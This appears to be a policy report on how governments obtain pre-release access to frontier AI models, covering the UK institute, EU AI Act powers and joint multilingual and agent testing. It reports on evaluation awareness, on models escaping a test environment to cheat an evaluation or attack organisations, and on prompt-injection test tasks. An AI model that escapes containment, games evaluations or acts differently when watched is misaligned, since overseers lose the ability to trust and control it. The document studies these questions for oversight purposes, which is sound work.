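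A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing new models with partners. The official added that it made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release three weeks earlier, so the policy can't have been a complete ban. It could have been that American agencies go first, if they had finished with Astra before AISI began. That order would make some sense, because a government would want to repair its networks before more people get a model that can break into them. But giving a model to a few dozen British testers adds much less risk than selling it to the public.

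It is also unclear whether the request explains why Mythos 5.1 was missing. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it does. Stan, following Politico, reports only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic might also have held the model back on its own initiative, after two of its other models were taken offline in June.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI later published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is better evidence that access had resumed.

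Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from Politico's report to the reversal. For Anthropic's most capable model, the gap was at least 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1. AISI's budget for 17 days is about £3.1 million, but little of that was wasted because staff had other work. The greater loss was time Britain could have used to warn its hospitals and companies.

### What an access agreement settles

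An access agreement sets what a developer lets a government test, when, and under what confidentiality terms. AISI and Google DeepMind signed one for research in December 2025, as part of the company's wider memorandum with the British government. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. CAISI has also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

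The number of days AISI gets with a model matters as much as the promise of early access. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before release and American agencies use the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows them, AISI would have ten days left. That is enough time for automated tests but too little for the expert probing that should follow a worrying result.

A developer wants to keep its unreleased model and launch date confidential, and the institute wants the same for its test questions. They also have to agree who else in government may see the results. AISI's finding about an attack on hospital software is of little use to a health ministry if the agreement bars AISI from sharing it.

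The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind plan joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Joint authorship gives outsiders more detail than a confidential letter, but it also gives the developer a say in the wording. Developers have reason to care about the wording. Anthropic lost the use of two models three days after Davies posted his results, though the post may or may not have been the cause. An institute should therefore settle in advance how long a developer may review a draft, what it may remove and whether it can block publication.

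The model usually stays on computers that the developer controls, so the agreement has to cover the testers' accounts, devices and records. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI's new agreements also allow tests in classified environments. This may mean placing the model on government machines, where a developer can reasonably demand strict security. But Butcher relays that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own defences would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A well-run government site might be safer than the developer's.

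Someone has to pay for the tokens an evaluation uses. At launch, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 AI Models*. Ten attempts at a long cyber exercise, with 100 million tokens each, would cost $10,000 at the input rate, or about $1,900 if nine tenths of the tokens were stored text charged at a tenth of that rate. Output would add somewhat to both figures. AISI could pay such a bill every week, so payment is the easiest term to agree on and gives the institute hardly any leverage over the other terms.

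The British agreements are also broader in aim than CAISI's. CAISI's centre on national security tests, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) promised AISI access to proprietary models, data and ideas for research, and the partners' early topics include monitoring models' reasoning and AI's effects on the economy. Such research helps an institute even when no launch is near, because its staff learn how a developer's models work and whom to contact at the company.

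The institute can enforce little under either arrangement. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the wider British memorandum is not legally binding, according to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*. An agreement between AISI and a developer also can't bind the US government, which is not a party to it.

### From ordinary use to the weights

An institute can get early access to a model that is only shallow, and it can study a model deeply after release. The forms of access below run from shallowest to deepest.

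| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send requests to the public version | What customers can get from the model, and how well its safeguards hold |
| Safeguards removed | Give it dangerous tasks that the public version refuses | What the model can do in the hands of someone who gets past the safeguards |
| Reasoning text | Read the working that the model writes before it acts | Whether it cheated, held back or treated the task as a test, so far as it wrote this down |
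| Further training | Retrain the model on chosen examples | Whether training brings out hidden abilities or strips away safeguards |
| Weights | Copy the model's trained parameters, run them anywhere and examine its internal activity | Which internal patterns drive its behaviour, with private tests that anyone holding the same copy can repeat |

Anthropic's paired models illustrate the difference between the first two rows. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but only Mythos 5.1 keeps its full cyber and biology capabilities, according to AWS (2026). The previous public version, Fable 5, did not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and deliberately gave worse answers about building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testers can see a refusal, but deliberately weakened answers are harder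 to recognise because they look like the normal output of a less capable model.

In September, AISI could still buy Fable 5.1, try to break its safeguards, and tell a health ministry if it succeeded. Without Mythos 5.1, it could not directly measure what a criminal would gain by breaking them.

Reasoning text matters most in tests of behaviour. Anthropic does not show ordinary users the raw reasoning of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A tester who saw only the model's actions could hardly have discovered this, and might have assumed that it would behave just as well outside a test.

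The figure makes good results much harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 tasks that it doesn't take for a test, testers need about 300 such tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If only 4% of runs qualify, they need about 7,500 runs, which raises the cost from $3,000 to $75,000 at AISI's average of $10 for a cyber run. Even that may not be enough, because the 4% could consist of unusual tasks, or of runs in which the model recognised the test without writing it down.

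A model can think it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested and its successors better behaved, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested.

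Deeper access could help settle the dispute. Researchers with the weights can look for internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. A developer can also run such experiments for them on its own machines, but the institute then has to trust that the developer ran the right model and reported everything. Further training offers a partial check for hidden ability. If a model that fails a cyber task succeeds after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the skill already. If it still fails, the testers may have trained it badly.

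The institute can do all of this with downloadable open-weight models without anyone's permission. For closed models, each deeper level of access requires the developer to trust the institute more and usually takes more engineering time on both sides.

### Does a well-funded institute secure access?

British ministers tend to attribute AISI's early access to developers' respect for it, and there is good evidence for this. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview in April, and one of a handful of organisations to get Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. No other non-US government has spent as much on an institute, and none seems to have had as much early access.

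Britain's loss of access in September 2026 is evidence that money and respect are not enough to secure early access to models. AISI was as well funded and as skilled when it was not given early access to Mythos 5.1 as when it tested Mythos 5. A large budget is not necessary either, since CAISI has agreements with five leading developers on about an eighth of AISI's budget. The White House asked two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to suspend AISI's access, not CAISI's. Unlike AISI, CAISI is part of a government with authority over the companies.

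Britain may have recovered its access in 17 days because AISI was worth lobbying for, which would support the original claim. This is plausible, since an American official is more likely to make an exception for testers who find serious faults than for an institute that would only repeat American tests. But the account of the lobbying comes from one newspaper report, and the administration may have changed its mind for other reasons. Two days before the reversal, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, which Reuters read as part of a softer attitude to safety rules.

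Money pays for staff who can start on the day a model arrives, tests that the developer doesn't have, and a secure place to keep the results. Skilled testers can get deeper access, because a developer gains little by preparing a special version for people who don't know how to use it. They are also useful to the company, which gets a list of faults to repair before criminals find them. An institute with these advantages can get access before others do.

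The developer decides whether to give anyone early access. It chooses the launch date, the version and how much of the model's reasoning testers may read, and it can change any of these if a competitor is about to release something. Its home government can then overrule it. Being based in London may do little to protect a developer from this. Google DeepMind is based there but belongs to an American company, and the Telegraph listed its models among those to which AISI regained access.

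A finance ministry should therefore treat early access as uncertain when it approves an institute's budget. If the ministry assumes that each model has a one-in-four chance of arriving late or not at all, it should expect an institute that plans to test 12 models before release to test only nine. Staff costs stay the same, so the cost per model rises by a third. The institute also needs useful work for the weeks when no model arrives, such as improving its networks or testing released models.

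### Findings without a power to delay

Even with access, AISI cannot stop a launch. In the Lords on 16 June, four days after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, one peer said that AISI had found ways around the model's safeguards before its launch, and that Anthropic had released it anyway. He said some of these weaknesses could let people extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and asked the government to give AISI a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain, according to Westminster Brief.

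The minister answered that AISI had tested the models, and that it and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies and regulators on protecting themselves. She added that regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own sectors. Sector regulators can address some of the dangers. For example, a health regulator can tell hospitals not to use a faulty model for diagnosis, but it has no power over a criminal abroad who uses the same model to attack a hospital.

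AISI's findings still had some influence, because developers can repair faults that testers report, and hospitals can patch their systems if someone warns them in time. But although Britain had tested Fable 5, it had no say in Anthropic's decision to release the model or Washington's decision to take it away.

### Three remedies and their limits

A statutory right of access would let AISI demand access to models, which it now has to request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that ending AISI's reliance on goodwill would require legislation. The European Union can already demand access from companies that sell there. A British law would probably be effective against a developer that wanted to sell in Britain but avoid scrutiny.

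A legal duty attached to selling a model in Britain would have worked less well in September. Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there, so the duty would not have covered it. Parliament could instead attach the duty to the company because it sells other models in Britain, but the company might then face contradictory orders. Under the June export ban, for example, Anthropic would have broken American law by giving a British citizen access to Fable 5. The September request was reportedly not an order, so a British legal duty might have given the companies a reason to decline it.

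Another objection is that compulsion could damage the cooperation that gives AISI its deepest access. A company acting under a legal order may hand over only the public version, on the last permitted day, and send lawyers to meetings. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to protect that cooperation. Supporters of a law can reply that it need only set a minimum, such as two weeks with a version that has its safeguards off, and leave the rest to agreement. They can also point out that goodwill between AISI and the companies didn't prevent the September interruption.

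A power to delay launches is harder to justify than a right of access. If Britain alone delayed a model, attackers could use it from elsewhere while British defenders waited. The cybersecurity experts made a similar complaint about the American order in June. The threat of a delay might still persuade a developer to repair a serious fault before launch. But to use the power responsibly, AISI would need a stated threshold, a route for appeal and evidence that could survive a court challenge, and a few days of testing rarely produce such evidence.

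Treaty terms would apply to the American government directly. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a multinational treaty on developing superintelligence safely, and Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. Trump prefers self-regulation, so neither is likely to produce a binding right to early access soon. Any treaty would probably also contain an exception for national security, which was the reason given for the September request.

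Britain has a better chance of securing a narrower deal, such as one under which AISI receives a model no later than, say, seven days after American testers do. The 2024 agreement between AISI and its American counterpart to share access to models did not prevent the interruption. A deal between the governments that set a fixed number of days and named an official to settle disputes would be harder to overlook. It would cost almost nothing to run, although the American government might want something in return.

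Cavanaugh and Camilleri favour **offering expertise** as the remedy. They argue that AISI has much to offer beyond pre-release testing. Because it is based in neither AI superpower, it could act as an honest broker on technical questions such as how to verify what an AI system is or trace what an AI agent has done. Evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software.

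This would make AISI more valuable to developers, but they may not have been the main obstacle in September. Anthropic said it wanted to add international partners quickly. The expertise would also have to appeal to American officials, and Britain has something to offer them in exchange. CAISI is small, and officials who want a quick review of each new model could use AISI's cyber ranges and the people who built them. AISI would then risk becoming a contractor for American priorities, with less time for British ones.

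Some peers want Britain to depend less on American companies. According to Westminster Brief, one peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Britain would have full access to that model, but criminals would still use the most capable models they could get, and AISI would still need to test those. The government would rather build technologies that other countries can't do without. It is putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware, about 24 times AISI's annual budget. This investment may eventually give Britain more bargaining power, but it will not give AISI immediate access to models.

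Of these remedies, the government-to-government deal would best address the September problem, while a modest right of access would cover cases where a company is unwilling to give access. In the meantime, AISI could ask developers for a clause covering requests from other governments to withhold a model. The company would tell AISI about such a request the same day, where the law allows, and keep a copy of the pre-release version for AISI to test later. AISI would still be unable to test the model before launch, but it could find out afterwards what British hospitals had been exposed to.

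## The European Union: legal powers to demand access

The European Union can fine a developer that refuses access to its models, whereas Britain has to ask for access. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had this power since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and exercises it through its AI Office. The law can give officials deeper access to a model than a voluntary agreement usually does. But it may not cover models that are not yet on sale, and the unit that evaluates models has only about 40 people.

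### What the AI Act allows

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that frontier models pass. Developers of models in this group must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Article 91 covers requests for information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines.

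| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to assess whether the developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through appointed experts, and request access to it | The information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
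| 101 | Fine the developer | The breach was intentional or negligent |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, and one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fine is less of a deterrent to a fast-growing company, because 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's if sales have tripled. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's main rules, so a developer can't reduce its maximum fine by refusing a test that would expose a fault.

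Some models aren't subject to these powers yet, because developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

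### From request to decision

If a health ministry in an EU country suspects that a newly released model makes attacks on hospitals easier, it can't order the developer to hand over the model, because only the Commission can enforce these rules. The ministry has to persuade the AI Office to act, perhaps through its national regulator. The Office may also act on an alert from the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026).

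The Office would probably begin by asking for the developer's own test results under Article 91. If these didn't settle the question, it would consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and the Commission would then adopt a decision requesting access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out what such a decision can demand, including the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal the test questions, a protection that AISI had to request in 2024.

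The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert has worked for any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice. These rules could exclude some of the best candidates, since people often learn to test frontier models by working for the companies that make them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own small unit.

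If the tests suggest a breach, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It can then impose a fine. Even without delays, the process could take 19 weeks from the first questions to the written reply. That estimate adds the regulation's 21-day minimum to assumed periods of four weeks for the developer to answer questions, two for the access decision, six for testing and four for drafting. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 12 weeks, so the findings might concern a model that few people still use.

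The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence on its face suggests an infringement. To use this power well, the Office would need convincing evidence within days, and it can't get that evidence from the model unless it already has access.

The AI Office's power to demand access is least clear for **models not yet on the EU market**. The Act's duties fall mainly on companies that place models on that market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before then. But a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will be among the most advanced, and the Office can use that notice to start asking about internal tests. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the Office can also demand the model itself.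 Developers may also give the EU access voluntarily before it can require them to. Before August 2026, when the Commission could not yet compel access, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

It is unclear whether the Commission could demand access to a model that a company offers only in America, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model is on the European market and that employee-level access includes running it without the safeguards. Anthropic could answer that Mythos 5.1 is a separate product. An American export ban like the one in June could also give the company contradictory orders, as it could under a British law.

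The Office has to protect both the developer's model and its own tests. Officials who copy a model's weights have to keep them safe from hostile states. Testing on the developer's machines avoids that risk, but it works only if the developer doesn't interfere. A developer accused of a breach can see the documents behind the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see more. The Commission can withhold its internal documents, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. To win a case, it might therefore have to reveal a private test that took months to build.

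The developer can also go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Challenging an access decision doesn't automatically suspend it, but the developer can ask the court for a suspension, and even a few weeks' delay would make a warning too late to be useful. The Commission has longer to impose a fine. It has five years, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

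### Staff, pay and budget

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament in about June 2026 that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026) gave a lower number in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, perhaps because of a different way of counting. The rest of the Office does much besides testing. The European Commission lists lawyers and economists among the Office's staff, and the Office has units for robotics and for promoting innovation.

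Many think this is too few. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 across the safety and compliance units. The Office was recruiting again in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

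The EU AI Office recruits slowly and under strict rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. The top of that range is about £90,000, roughly AISI's level 4, although EU staff pay little tax on their salaries. Recruits must be EU citizens, and Transformer reports political pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. About nine months after applications closed, the Office still had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which involves evaluating models, though it has since done so.

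AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and pay them more than the Office can, and at least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. The Office has also attracted good people, including one from AISI and another from Google. Its legal powers may help it recruit, because they let researchers do more about a bad result than notify the developer.

The best-known figure for the AI Office's budget is €46.5 million, which Transformer takes from the Center for Future Generations. It is probably start-up funding rather than annual spending, because Transformer compares it with AISI's initial £100 million. The annual cost of testing has to be estimated. If each of 40 people costs €120,000 a year including overheads, the safety unit costs €4.8 million a year. Outside contracts add about €3 million, bringing the total to €7.8 million, or about $9 million. That is close to CAISI's $10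 million appropriation and about a tenth of AISI's budget. CAISI can borrow experts from the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories, but the AI Office has no equivalent of either.

### What contractors do and what must stay inside

In 2025 the Commission invited bids to help the Office judge the risks of general-purpose models. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That is the planned value, not money spent. Five of its six lots each cover a kind of risk:

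- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

The remaining lot pays for software and cloud support to test AI agents. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asks contractors for risk models and thresholds, new tests that stay private to the Commission, and regular briefings. Contractors must also do red-teaming and uplift studies on demand.

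FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the weapons lot, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It leads a group with SecureBio, the risk-modelling organisation SaferAI and three subcontractors, and is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. According to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), the consultancy won the sociotechnical lot with partners including TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the work will run to the end of 2028.

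A forum post encouraging bids, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, puts the weapons lot at €1.8 million, the cyber lot at €2 million and the loss-of-control lot at €1.8 million. Over three years, the weapons lot comes to €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 for each of the six organisations. One uplift trial, at the $306,000 estimated earlier, would take more than 40% of the lot's annual funding. The cyber lot could pay for three to ten realistic test networks, but nothing would be left to run them.

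For the same €600,000 a year, the Office could employ about five more people. The main advantage of contracting is flexibility. Five employees could hardly cover virology, toxic chemistry, nuclear materials, red-teaming and software engineering, and the Office would need each specialist for only part of the year. Contractors also don't have to be EU citizens. The Office can also benefit from work that others have already paid for, since SecureBio had an earlier contract to develop biological tests for CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). But if SecureBio misses a danger, both the Office and CAISI may miss it.

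The Office still needs people who can tell whether a contractor's result is right. If a contractor reports that a model can't break into a hospital network, someone has to check the token budget, the scaffold and the transcripts. Some checks are cheap. Repeating a tenth of a 780-run cyber round costs about $780 in computing, and reading the 78 transcripts takes about 20 hours. The Office can also test the contractor with a task whose answer the Office already knows.

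Staff also have to choose the threat scenarios and decide what result would justify action. A contractor can advise on both, but officials have to defend the decision to the developer and perhaps to judges. If they can't explain why the test was fair, the developer's experts may persuade the court that it was unfair.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone won't be enough, because developers still make the judgements behind their safety claims. They decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her point applies to the token budgets developers choose for cyber tests. The Office can already ask about these budgets under Article 91, but its staff need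 to know to ask.

She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier developers. This would give officials a much better view of unreleased models, but placing two people at each of five companies would take up a quarter of the safety unit's staff.

### The 2026 inquiries

The Office began using its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, found the Office "very cooperative" before August and took the new requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be prepared.

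Events in July led to a more serious test. Stan reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisation.

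By early December, formal investigations seemed likely. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Seven weeks after the press first reported the inquiries, the public still knew about the breaches mainly from the companies.

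Opening a formal investigation would move the Commission closer to imposing a fine but would not by itself give it more information. Under the July regulation, the Commission can request information, evaluate models and demand measures without first opening proceedings. How much it learns depends on what it asks for. A company's summary of an incident may leave out the most important step, while the full transcripts would show how an agent got out and whether anyone noticed. AISI took days to review its own July incident, even with complete records. The AI Office would have to do similar work from records that the companies select, although it can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers.

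The companies' best defence may be the research exemption. Both incidents happened during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption covers work before a model reaches the market, so it would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. It also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The models attacked real organisations, though OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that they never meant to test outside their own systems.

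The ruling would matter well beyond these two cases. If a court reads the exemption broadly, the Office will have little power over a model during the months when a warning would be most useful. A narrow reading would make developers accountable for their internal tests and might give the Office a way to see models earlier.

### What member states gain by pooling

Split equally, the estimated €7.8 million a year comes to less than €300,000 per member state, about what IFP allows for one technical post in America. No country could test frontier models with one person. Acting together also gives small states bargaining power that they couldn't get by spending more. If Malta alone threatened a developer with a fine, the developer could stop selling there, but leaving the whole EU would mean losing one of the world's largest markets.

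Pooling evaluations at EU level doesn't guarantee that every government gets the results. Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to send its findings to national health ministries, and confidentiality rules may prevent it from sharing the most useful details. Each country still needs people who can read an evaluation, ask the Office the right questions and apply the answers to its hospitals. National authorities also share enforcement of the wider AI Act, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes, so they need technical staff anyway.

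Larger states keep more of the evaluation work for themselves, mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The AI Office can't order the French or German intelligence services to reveal which groups are attacking hospitals or how. France's institute, INESIA, draws on the national cybersecurity agency. Germany's large cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can combine technical work with classified knowledge.

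This division of labour makes sense if the two levels cooperate. The Commission can compel a developer to provide a model, while a national agency can identify which attacks are worth testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. A useful start would be to let national experts with security clearance design tests, with secret details removed, for the AI Office to run under Article 92. Otherwise France and Germany may each build facilities to test models that only the Commission can demand.

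## Joint tests by the international network and reliance on shared results

EU law can force developers to open their models to testers, but the International Network, whose members are the EU and nine countries, has no such power. Its members agree on methods, share test tasks and have run three joint exercises. As far as the published reports show, none of these exercises included an unreleased model. A small country can learn a good deal about testing this way, but it gets much less help in deciding what to do about a model that is about to be released.

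### What members share

CAISI founded the Network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members renamed it a year later and dropped the word "safety". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributed the new focus on measurement to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain is the coordinator for 2026 and leads the writing of the Network's guidance.

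Members routinely share methods, but they have made no firm promise to share results. Their 2024 mission statement allowed for sharing the results of domestic evaluations where appropriate, which leaves the decision to whoever holds the results. The Network's 2026 publications cover how to plan, run and report an evaluation, but don't commit members to giving each other unpublished findings. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) still listed what evaluators should and shouldn't share as an open question for the Network. If AISI found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, its membership wouldn't oblige it to tell another member, such as Kenya, and its agreement with the developer might forbid it.

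### The first two joint exercises

| Exercise | Models | What the members tested | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, skill in several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan |
| July 2025, leaks and fraud | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | Safe behaviour by agents in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
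| July 2025, cyber | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 public hacking tasks | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |

The first exercise was a small pilot on a model that Meta had released four months earlier. It was useful mainly because it showed the institutes how easily they could get different answers to the same question. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes from the earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

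The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute ran the tests and sent the answers to the other members, whose native speakers judged whether each was acceptable. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests in slightly different computing environments to see how much the environment affected the results. The headline figures come from one run per language.

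On average, the judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and both were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, English trailed the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

A third model also graded every answer, and its grades differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the answer began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the model graded it as acceptable because of the warning. Software grading makes large tests cheap, so these errors matter most to institutes that can't afford many human judges.

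### Agents, leaks and fraud

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third exercise, which the members describe as their largest. The exercise tested agents, models that plan their own steps and use tools such as an email program. Every member except the United States took part, though the cyber testers used code that CAISI had written.

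Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud. Each of the two models attempted 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as inventing an identity and applying for a social security number. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. In the remaining tasks, the user had been careless, for example by asking the agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so nothing real was stolen or leaked.

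The closed model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The open-weight model passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. In the second exercise, which tested only conversation, the best scores reached about 99%. The two exercises aren't strictly comparable because the models and topics differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe.

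These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure. Incompetence can also make a model look safe. In the leak tests, the open-weight model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which handled Farsi, concluded that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

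With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so most of the gaps between neighbouring languages could be due to chance. Institutes can also calculate pass rates differently. Canada reports an English pass rate of 57.1% for the closed model, while France reports 60%. The difference would make sense if France left out about eight tasks that the annotators had been unable to assess.

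The two grading models' scores differed from people's in about 23% and 28% of cases, more often than in the second exercise. The models classed a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as innocent. They were usually more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin, so an institute can't correct the error by adjusting every score in the same direction.

### The cyber tests

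Britain led the cyber tests, which its institute ran with Australia and the EU AI Office. They gave two models ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The three institutes started from the same set-up, then each changed different settings, such as the token limit, instructions or tools. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The statistical model the members chose has no term for which institute ran a test. The exercise therefore shows which settings matter but doesn't measure how much the three institutes' results would differ if they ran exactly the same test.

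The choice of tasks mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode, a collection of 79 tasks, but only 10.5% on Cybench, a harder collection of 40. The other model's rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. A success rate therefore tells a ministry very little unless it also knows which tasks were used.

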